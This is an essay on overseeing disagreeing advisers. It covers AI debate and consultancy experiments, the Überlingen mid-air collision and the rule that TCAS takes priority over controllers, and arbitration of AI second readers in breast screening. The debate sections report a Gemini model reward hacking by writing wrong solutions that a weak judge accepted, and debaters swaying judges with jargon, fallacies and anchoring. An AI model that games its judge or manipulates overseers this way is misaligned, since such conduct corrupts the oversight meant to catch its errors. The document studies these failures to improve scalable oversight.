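| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61.4% before consultancy, 63.2% before debate | 60.0% | 70.1% |
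| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% before consultancy, 41.3% before debate | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Judges were right more often with debate than with consultancy, except when GPT-4 did the arguing in 2023. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as human debaters did, often repeated itself and lied unconvincingly. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

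In the Covid-19 study, judges improved by about seven points after a debate, whether their prior beliefs were mainstream or sceptical. For the mainstream judges, the main advantage of debate over consultancy was that they switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often, in 8.6% of debates compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

The 2026 result is weaker evidence than it looks. The debate group started at 41.3% accuracy, so random guessing would have raised it to about 50%. The percentages imply that the group had 92 members, too few to distinguish its final 57.6% from guessing. Accuracy rose more when Carro and colleagues combined judges' verdicts by majority vote, from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. When they gave confident judges more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having judges discuss the debate with each other afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

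The gains from debate may also depend on what information the judge lacks. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges on several types of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant was assigned a side at random. It reliably beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Results on other tasks were mixed, so some of debate's benefit may come from supplying evidence rather than from testing arguments.

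An organisation cannot assume that debate will help an AI judge as it helps people. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* likens a person checking one AI's answers to consultancy. But in consultancy the AI is assigned to defend a wrong answer half the time, unlike an ordinary chatbot, so consultancy looks worse than everyday advice.

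The published counts from the Covid-19 study show how much this matters. Judges were right in 84% of the sessions in which the consultant defended the right answer, and in 37% of those in which it defended the wrong one. If an adviser is right with probability c and people respond to it in the same way, their accuracy will be

0.84c + 0.37(1 − c).

This equals debate's 70.1% when c is about 0.70. If the adviser is more accurate than that, people would do better to hear it alone than to hear one AI defend the right answer and another defend a wrong one.

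An adviser is less accurate in the cases that another adviser disputes. In the opening section's worked example, the better adviser's accuracy fell from 90% overall to 69% in disputed cases. In those cases, debate would do about as well as consultancy, and would do better than consultancy if the two advisers were more evenly matched. An overseer should therefore save debate for contested answers.

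Debate also has an advantage when advisers are persuasive. Khan and colleagues made advisers more persuasive by having a model generate several arguments and selecting the one most likely to convince a judge. This made AI judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, wrong answers convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy, even when the AIs could choose which answer to defend.

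### Persuasive falsehoods

Persuasion can still lead judges away from the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about four detective stories. One AI accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement by adding technical jargon, using logical fallacies, making the speeches longer, or making an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion.

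These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only speeches that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, but an AI trained to win could find techniques that nobody thought to test. Recognising a technique may help people resist it, as the 88 participants who correctly identified the side using one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

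Judges were also right more often when the AI accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). But each story always had the same speaking order, so this may only mean that two of the four stories were easier.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judging whether each solution was correct. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a form of reward hacking. When a critic attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. In early trials, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit its objections to 150 words, which also restricted how well it could explain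 a real mistake.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can also build an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Suppose Alice claims that an enormous number is prime, when it is the product of two primes that neither AI can find. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no factor. One of those 1,000 claims is false. Her opponent, Bob, may know that the number isn't prime from a test that the judge doesn't understand, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. If he has to choose one claim to attack, he will almost certainly choose a true one and lose.

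Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It undermines the original hope, because here refuting a lie is much harder than telling it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a reply in which Bob estimates the probability that each claim is true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then challenge one of his estimates. In the example, Bob can assign 99.9% to the claim about each range. Across 1,000 ranges, these estimates imply about one false claim, which is enough to doubt the conclusion. Alice doesn't know which range contains the factor either, so whichever estimate she challenges, she can probably show only that 99.9% should have been 100%, and she gains almost nothing.

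The method's guarantee requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. Some true claims may have no stable argument, especially if they depend on a long chain of steps that must all hold.

An overseer reading a long AI analysis can ask a second adviser how confident it is in each step. If an argument needs 20 steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 36%.

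### Mistakes that nobody disputes

Debate can expose an error only if someone challenges it. In the experiments with human judges, the researchers always assigned one debater to defend the right answer. Two real advisers may both be wrong, especially if they are copies of the same model, as the debaters are in many experiments. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as graders, debates among the graders never did better than the strongest grader alone.

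Discussion can lead AI judges to abandon a correct minority view. Carro and colleagues had AI judges discuss their verdicts in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned 16.5% of right answers and only 8.6% of wrong ones. In panels of different models with different simulated backgrounds, minority judges abandoned 11.1% of right answers and 27.8% of wrong ones. Mixing models may help, though the simulated backgrounds could also explain the difference. The overseer should record each adviser's answer before the advisers see one another's.

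### Assigned sides and real disagreements

The original proposal doesn't require either AI to lie. Both can give the same answer, and either can argue that the question is too hard to settle. Most experimenters assign opposite sides so that they can test whether the judge picks the correct answer. But an AI told to argue against another's answer will object whether that answer is right or wrong. The fact that it objects is therefore no evidence, like the agreement of Goldman's blind followers, and only the content of its objection counts. If the second AI disagrees without being told to, the disagreement itself can also be evidence.

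*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debates without assigned sides. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, another was free to agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher than when it heard only the first AI, on a measure that gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions. In those pairings, its rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

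In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solution less often after the critic had responded, and tended to treat the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but an overseer can apply the same two tests. The critic should be better than the overseer at spotting mistakes, and the overseer should check what the critic points to.

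### What an overseer can borrow

Quotations that the overseer can check are the best supported of these tools. Khan and colleagues compared three versions of their debates with AI judges. Accuracy was highest when the debaters could only quote from the story, lower when they could quote and argue, and lowest when they could only argue. Without genuine quotations, a debater can invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. In the detective debates, participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other things, such as motive. Better judges may pay more attention to evidence anyway, so this doesn't prove that telling people to look for it would help.

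The overseer also needs to open the source, because a genuine quotation can still mislead. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies where human judges chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent who has read the same document can supply what the first adviser left out.

The overseer can show each adviser the other's answer and ask it to identify the most serious mistake. One round is often enough when the overseer can examine the answer itself. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added no measurable benefit. *Confirmation bias* (2025) similarly describes a comparison in which the strongest alternative to debate was "double consultancy", where the judge reads a separate case for each answer. More rounds make sense when the overseer can't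 see the evidence. In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could respond to the other.

The overseer can also ask about the point on which the disagreement depends. But Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. It may be more useful to narrow the dispute, as in the prime-number debate, until it reaches something the overseer can check without trusting either side.

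Suppose a tenant asks two AIs whether she can end her lease early. One answers yes and the other no. She gives both the full lease and asks each to quote the clause it relies on. The first quotes a clause that lets her leave after a year with two months' notice. The second quotes the next sentence, which says this right applies only if she owes no rent. She asks both whether anything else in the lease prevents her from leaving, and neither finds anything. The disagreement now depends on whether she owes rent, which she can check in her bank statements.

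## The Überlingen collision and the rule on whom pilots obey

Pilots on course for a mid-air collision have less than a minute to act, unlike the tenant, who can take an evening to check her bank statements. Aviation rules therefore specify in advance which adviser pilots should follow.

Pilots have two advisers to help them avoid collisions. An air traffic controller watches aircraft on radar and gives instructions by radio. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a computer on board, tracks nearby aircraft and orders the crew to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. Controllers' instructions are normally binding, but the crew flies the aircraft and has to act even when the two conflict. The rules for that situation were unclear in 2002, when two aircraft collided near Überlingen and 71 people died.

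### The last minute

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs what happened from radar data, cockpit recordings and a memory chip in the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

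Zurich controllers were responsible for that airspace, but only one was working. His colleague had gone to rest, as night staff had done for years with management's knowledge. He was using two workstations with different radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen took up most of his attention. Because of maintenance, his radar lacked the visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The main telephone lines were off too, and the backup had a fault. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried 11 times to phone him but could not get through.

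At 21:34:42 Universal Time, 50 seconds before the collision, TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. Seven seconds later the controller, who had finally noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. His message lasted nearly eight seconds. As it ended, at 21:34:56, the Tupolev was starting to descend, but its TCAS ordered "climb, climb". At the same moment the Boeing's TCAS ordered "descend, descend", and its captain obeyed.

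In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS had issued an instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. At 21:35:03 the controller repeated his instruction and told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. Thinking he had solved the problem, he turned back to the Airbus.

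At 21:35:10 TCAS told the Boeing's pilots to descend faster. They reported their descent by radio nine seconds later, but the controller did not hear them. At 21:35:24 TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster, and the copilot spoke up again. Eight seconds later the Boeing's tail struck the Tupolev's left wing at 34,890 feet, and everyone on both aircraft died.

The BFU assumes that the Tupolev crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The crew had already begun to descend when the TCAS order to climb came, and the controller's second message seemed to confirm their choice. But both messages came from the same controller, so the second was no more independent of the first than a second run of the same chatbot would be.

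### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance, direction and closing speed, and recalculates every second how long it will be until that aircraft is closest to its own. It announces traffic about 48 seconds before that point at cruising height. If the two aircraft would still pass too close vertically, it gives an order, called a resolution advisory, at about 35 seconds.

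When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so it received the order to descend, and neither aircraft had to cross the other's height. Pilots should react within five seconds and take about three more to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If both crews had done this, 28 of the 36 seconds before the paths crossed would have remained, and each aircraft would have moved a little over 700 feet by the crossing.

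| Tupolev | Boeing | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs, obeying TCAS | Descends, obeying TCAS | About 1,500 feet |
| Descends, obeying the controller | Stays level, ignoring TCAS | About 1,100 feet |
| Descends, obeying the controller | Descends, obeying TCAS | None |

The top row is an estimate, but a simulation by Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, also found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The middle row uses the height the Tupolev had lost by the collision. A rule that always put the controller first would therefore probably also have saved the two aircraft, which collided because each crew followed a different adviser.

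The danger of a half-adopted rule can be put in a formula. Suppose a controller tells one crew to do the opposite of what TCAS has ordered, and each crew independently obeys TCAS with probability p. The aircraft will move in the same direction if the crew with conflicting instructions obeys the controller and the other crew obeys TCAS, which has probability

p(1 − p).

This is zero if nobody obeys TCAS or if everybody does, 9% if 90% of crews obey it, and 25% if half of them do. So moving from one rule to the other can make this kind of conflict more dangerous until most crews have changed.

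### What the manuals said

According to the Tupolev's manual, the most important way to avoid a collision was to follow the controller's instructions and keep a lookout. The manual described TCAS as an additional instrument, and one table listed TCAS orders as recommendations. But it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. A crew that received opposite instructions from the controller and TCAS could not follow all of these rules.

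Other documents were little better. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, but also said pilots must follow its orders over a controller's conflicting clearance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. A European training leaflet stated plainly that TCAS came first, but it was not legally binding on either aircraft because the countries concerned did not belong to the body that issued it.

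The crews' training also differed. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to TCAS orders in a simulator. The Tupolev's operator had no suitable simulator, and Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights. The two pilots at the controls had made only 16 flights abroad between them that year in aircraft with TCAS, and their employer said neither had ever dealt with an alert. The Tupolev's crew therefore had little experience to make up for the unclear manual.

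### The near-collision in Japan and the new rule

The same conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 carrying 677 people between them, came within about 130 feet of each other near Yaizu, Japan. Eurocontrol's *Near collision over Yaizu* (ACAS II Bulletin, 2022) describes how a controller cleared the 747 to climb through the DC-10's altitude, noticed the mistake and told the 747 to descend. At that moment TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

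The 747's pilot could see the DC-10's vapour trail and believed the controller had taken all the traffic into account, so he descended. The DC-10 crew followed their TCAS instruction and descended too. Both crews took violent avoiding action at the last moment, which injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously. If the 747 had followed its TCAS instruction to climb, it would have been at about 37,800 feet when the aircraft were closest, 800 feet above the DC-10's original height.

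The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) shows that by June 2001 investigators had identified the conflict between the 747's manoeuvre and its warning system. They recommended a study of how pilots react to such warnings. After Überlingen, Fullbrook (2002) reported that the Japanese investigators wanted international regulations to put TCAS orders ahead of controllers' instructions. BFU recommended the same in October 2002.

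ICAO then amended its provisions. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction. They may refuse only if obeying would clearly endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Believing they can see the other aircraft does not exempt them from these rules.

Under procedures that already existed in 2002, a controller who hears that a crew is following a TCAS order must not try to change the aircraft's flight path. Until the crew returns to its clearance, the controller is also no longer responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others affected by its manoeuvre. These procedures depend on the controller hearing the crew's report, and the Zurich controller did not hear it, so BFU recommended that aircraft send TCAS orders to controllers automatically.

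### Reversing an order

TCAS could have responded better to a crew that disobeyed it. The version in the Japanese aircraft could not reverse an order in an encounter like theirs. The newer version at Überlingen could, but only if the aircraft it would now tell to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. The two jets were descending at nearly the same rate and were less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS did not reverse its orders.

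Engineers had developed a change to this logic before the collision. In Eurocontrol's simulation, the modified software reversed the order, and the aircraft passed safely provided the Boeing's crew obeyed and climbed. Version 7.1, now mandatory in Europe, allows reversals in similar cases. This makes the system less dependent on both crews following the rule, though at least one still has to.

### Whether pilots obey TCAS

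Pilots have not consistently obeyed the rule, even though it is clear. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 initial orders that lasted at least eight seconds, using a year of radar data that covered more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. In *What's going on up there?*, an article about the study, Drozdowski and Michalski classed only 38% of the orders as followed. In another 58%, pilots did not follow the order or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder to pilots and controllers, puts opposite manoeuvres alone at 34%.

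The strict test accounts for part of this shortfall. A pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds to react and then accelerates at the standard rate needs 8.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, so even a textbook response would narrowly fail a check at eight seconds. Results were markedly better at 12 seconds, but pilots were still flying almost a third of orders incorrectly. According to FlightGlobal, compliance with orders to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, however long the orders lasted, and opposite reactions reached 22%.

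The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply, so the figures don't show how often they chose a controller's instruction over a TCAS order. Some may have thought the order unnecessary, and others may have reacted too slowly. Whatever the reason, incorrect responses reduced the vertical distance between the aircraft, while correct ones increased it.

Training is one possible remedy. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that only about 30% of the pilots surveyed had trained for some of the less common orders, such as those that require an aircraft to pass through the other aircraft's altitude. About 5% of pilots involved in cases where a crew did not follow an order said they had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Airbus also offers a function that uses the autopilot and flight guidance to help crews carry out orders correctly.

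### When a fixed priority is justified

One argument for putting TCAS first is that pilots have little time. A TCAS order leaves them about 35 seconds, and the Zurich controller took nearly eight seconds to give his first instruction. If the Tupolev's crew had asked him to reconsider and waited for his answer, they could not have counted on avoiding the other plane.

Pilots also need to coordinate with people they cannot consult. The Tupolev crew did not know that the Boeing had received the opposite order. In 84% of the encounters in Michalski and Drozdowski's data, only one aircraft received an order, so for most pilots who disobeyed, the other crew had no matching order. But a pilot can't tell whether the other crew has an order, so a rule that applied only when they did would be useless in practice.

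The remaining condition is that one adviser is better at the narrow task. TCAS cannot plan a route or manage an airport's arrivals, but it updates its calculation every second, whereas the Zurich radar picture updated every 12 seconds. When the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, the Boeing had already begun to descend. Controllers' excellent record of keeping aircraft apart on ordinary days is a poor guide here, because TCAS gives an order only when normal separation seems to have failed. A controller-first rule would also not help when the controller hasn't noticed the danger. If the Airbus had occupied the Zurich controller for another minute, TCAS would have been the crews' only source of instructions.

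Pilots' own eyesight is no more reliable. The Tupolev's commander saw the Boeing almost a minute before the collision, but nobody can reliably estimate another aircraft's height and path on a dark night. The 747's pilot had excellent visibility and still chose the wrong direction. An exception to the rule for pilots who feel sure would have applied in just the cases where it was most needed.

A good track record alone doesn't justify this kind of priority. DeepMind's hurricane model often beats the official forecasts, but forecasters have hours to examine its predicted track and can use evidence that it may lack. They also issue one forecast for everyone, so they don't have to guess what another forecaster is doing. Requiring them to always follow the model would lose their judgement without gaining the speed and coordination that pilots need.

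The TCAS rule is a deliberate default. The people who wrote it examined the possible conflicts beforehand, when they had time, and stated when it applies, whereas someone who follows one adviser out of habit does not examine the case. The rule also differs from a compulsory stop in prescribing software, because the pilot keeps control of the aircraft and can refuse an order that would endanger it.

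### What the rule costs

Pilots must sometimes obey TCAS orders that turn out to be unnecessary. TCAS works independently of the aircraft's navigation system, so it may order a manoeuvre even though a climbing aircraft is about to level off safely below another. The crew can't wait to find out whether the order is needed, and obeying it takes the aircraft away from the height its controller expects. Airbus has a function that reduces the number of orders in congested airspace. Pilots should also be more likely to comply if fewer orders are unnecessary, since hospital staff learned to distrust drug alerts that were usually wrong.

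A manoeuvre that avoids one aircraft could bring the crew closer to another. Michalski and Drozdowski found no encounter in which TCAS had to deal with several threats at once. Such encounters therefore seem rare, but a year of data is weak evidence about very rare accidents.

Some of TCAS's limits are known well enough to write into the rule. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and close to the ground it gives no orders to climb or descend. The Tupolev's manual gave a ground-proximity warning priority over a simultaneous TCAS order. Other failures depend on the other aircraft or its crew. Some aircraft fly with TCAS out of service or in a mode that announces traffic but gives no orders. The Boeing's crew at Überlingen did everything the later rule would have required, but died because the Tupolev's crew did not.

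Rules can also fail when the person they depend on is unavailable. The Karlsruhe controllers could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but they had to coordinate with Zurich before acting outside their own area and could not reach it. The BFU thought a broadcast would have caused confusion and very probably would not have prevented the collision. Even so, an organisation that gives one adviser priority should decide what happens when that adviser is silent or out of service.

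It should also give someone the job of studying each case in which the rule failed or people ignored it, and the authority to change the rule quickly. The near-collision in Japan had exposed the conflict between TCAS and controllers well over a year before Überlingen, and the software change that might have saved the two aircraft already existed.

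## Scans on which a radiologist and an AI disagree

Breast screening services have time to settle a disagreement by having more people look at the images. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), two trained readers, such as radiologists or specialist radiographers, examine each woman's mammogram and decide whether to recall her for further tests. This is called double reading. If the two disagree, other readers arbitrate. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want to recall the woman, to avoid needless recalls.

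Double reading takes a lot of staff, and Britain has about 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs. One remedy is to let an AI do the second reading. The AI disagrees with the first reader more often than a human second reader would, so its value depends heavily on how arbitrators treat its advice.

### An AI as the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using the records of 50,000 women from two London centres, as part of the AIMS project. In the human arm, they used the opinions two readers had given at the time, mostly in 2016. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second reader with an AI from Google, which employed several of the researchers. The AI could not process about 9% of the women's mammograms, for reasons such as breast implants,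 and 45,602 women remained in the analysis.

Whenever a centre's rules called for arbitration, a pair of new readers decided the case. The 22 new readers made 8,732 decisions across the two arms. Each pair looked at the woman's current images and those from her previous screening, if she had any. They then saw the first reader's notes and either the second reader's notes or the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. The AI displayed no scores and had not used the previous images.

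The researchers knew which women had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months of the mammogram. The original screening had found 352 of these cancers. Another 136 were interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings, and the next screening found the other 235. Including the later cancers let the researchers test whether the AI would have led to earlier diagnoses. In the table, "before arbitration" means that at least one of the two readers had flagged the woman.

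| | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity for interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity for cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity for all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
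| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers as the human arm. After arbitration, its overall lead in sensitivity shrank from 9.7 percentage points to 1.2, and the remaining lead could be due to chance. The AI arm still passed the study's main test, which required its sensitivity and specificity to be no more than five points below the human arm's.

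Estimates that leave out the arbitrators may overstate how much AI improves cancer detection. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran the same AI on mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS services. In their simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI raised the cancer detection rate by 18% to 20%. Warren and colleagues, who used real arbitrators, found a rise of less than 3%.

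Arbitrators kept more than nine in ten of the cancers that the original screening had found, but they did no better than chance at telling later cancers from false alarms. In the AI arm, they upheld the flags for about 25% of the flagged women with a later cancer and about 27% of those without cancer. In the human arm, the figures were 41% and 40%. Arbitrators also cancelled a larger share of flags in the AI arm, perhaps because they distrusted the AI or because more of the findings it marked looked harmless.

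Some of the losses had nothing to do with AI, because two panels of qualified people can reach different verdicts on the same evidence. In the human arm, the new arbitrators dismissed about 26 cancers that the original arbitrators had caught from the same images and much the same notes.

Replacing the second reader with AI halved ordinary readings but raised arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. But on that assumption, their published counts give a reduction of about 34%, or 31% after including the mammograms that two people must still read because the AI can't process them.

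### The 93 dismissed cancers

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had flagged and who did have cancer or later developed it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 came to light at the next screening. For 84 of the women, experts had recorded where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, so the researchers could check the AI's boxes:

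| Position of the AI's boxes | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer and nowhere else | 24 |
| On the cancer and also elsewhere | 20 |
| On one cancer, in a woman with more than one | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |

The AI had therefore located a cancer in 48 of the 84 women, or 57%. It had also drawn an average of 1.27 misplaced boxes per dismissed woman, compared with 0.12 per woman without cancer. An arbitrator who sees that two of three boxes surround nothing suspicious may discount the third.

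Earlier images probably also contributed to the dismissals. Three-quarters of the 93 women had some, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. Arbitrators reported that these images had changed their decision in 66% or 71% of such cases (the paper gives both figures). A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, and the AI could not tell that it had not changed. But a slow-growing cancer can look unchanged too, so arbitrators who rely too heavily on an earlier image can be misled.

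Not all of these dismissals were failures of judgement. In 36 cases there was no cancer inside the AI's boxes for the arbitrators to find. Recalling these women might still have helped, since further tests could have revealed a cancer nearby. Kelly and colleagues found that when the AI flagged a future interval cancer, it marked the correct breast 88% of the time but the exact spot only 58% of the time. Other AI tools have the same weakness. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, an American study of women with previous breast surgery or biopsy markers, includes ten interval cancers to which an AI had given an intermediate or high risk score, and the AI had marked the right place in only three of them.

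Some cancers also leave no visible trace on the earlier mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancers. The radiologists saw no abnormality in 69% of cases. In a smaller review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists who knew about the later diagnosis judged that 19 of 46 interval cancers had shown nothing on the earlier scan, only eight were clear misses, and the rest had shown minimal signs. An AI may pick up a pattern that people can't see, but an arbitrator who can't see it has to rely on the AI's output alone.

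The arbitrators also had to find these cancers among many false alarms, and they correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 women without cancer. Deferring to the AI would have meant recalling those 2,307 women along with all 93 who had cancer, or about 25 women without cancer for each one with it. Among the women they recalled in the AI arm, the ratio was about four to one.

Real mistakes are most likely among the 13 cancers that the original screening had found, because other readers had seen enough on the same images to recall those women. The scans of the 24 women whose only boxes were on the cancer are also worth re-examining.

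### Whether panels discount an AI's flag

We can't tell from the London figures whether arbitrators would have treated the same findings differently if a colleague had marked them. The ScreenTrustCAD trial at a Stockholm hospital allows a closer comparison (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's answers. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. This panel could see the AI's score and its outline of the suspicious area.

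In *Human-AI interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD trial* (2025), the researchers broke down the panel's decisions by who had raised the flag. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results:

| Flagged by | Women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
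| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

In each of the first two rows, one reader flagged the mammogram and two cleared it, but the panel was three times as likely to recall the woman if the one who flagged it was a radiologist rather than the AI. Out of 1,000 mammograms flagged by one radiologist alone, the panel recalled 142 women, of whom about five had cancer. Out of 1,000 flagged by the AI alone, the panel recalled 46, of whom about ten had cancer. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a similar contrast for invasive cancers, which were found in 13% of the women recalled on the AI's flag alone and about 3% of those recalled on one radiologist's.

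Dembrower and colleagues think that panels leaned towards "no recall" for women flagged only by the AI because they knew that two radiologists had seen nothing suspicious. That would be a bias against the AI, but the table doesn't prove it. Suppose the AI flags a few striking abnormalities and many harmless specks of calcium. A panel that applied the same standard to everybody would then recall few of the women the AI flagged and find cancer in a large share of those it recalled. The important figure is the number of cancers among the women the panels chose not to recall, which AuntMinnie reports the researchers planned to count after a longer follow-up.

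The mammograms that both radiologists flagged and the AI cleared are better evidence of uneven treatment. The panel recalled more than half of these women and found one cancer for every 40 recalls. When only the AI had flagged the mammogram, the panel found one for every four to five recalls. Two radiologists who agree may be making the same mistake, as panels of language models often do.

One radiologist plus the AI still did better in the trial than two radiologists, finding 261 cancers rather than 250, with 4% fewer recalls. Of the cancers found in the trial, 19 were flagged only by the AI, which marked the right place in all of them. This doesn't show that the AI's marks are always reliable, because the panel had already filtered out any flags it found unconvincing.

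Panels elsewhere have set different standards. In the GEMINI study, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, followed 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. The AI's opinion stayed hidden until the usual readers and arbitrators had finished, and a further review took place if they had cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, gave an AI's flags to a German panel of two readers and a programme director. The table compares how the three panels handled cases that would not have led to a recall, or in Stockholm and Germany even to a discussion, without the AI:

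| Study | Extra cases reviewed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | 1,898 | 87 (4.6%) | 19 |
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 |

The German panel recalled about four times as large a share of these women as the other two panels, and made about 15 recalls for each cancer found, compared with five for the others. The studies used different AIs, thresholds and populations, so the figures can't show which panel was right, but they do show that "the radiologists will check the AI's flags" can describe very different practices. All nine invasive cancers that only the German AI flagged were of a relatively low-risk type, while the AI missed four of a more aggressive type that human readers had found. The number of extra cancers found may therefore overstate how much the women benefit.

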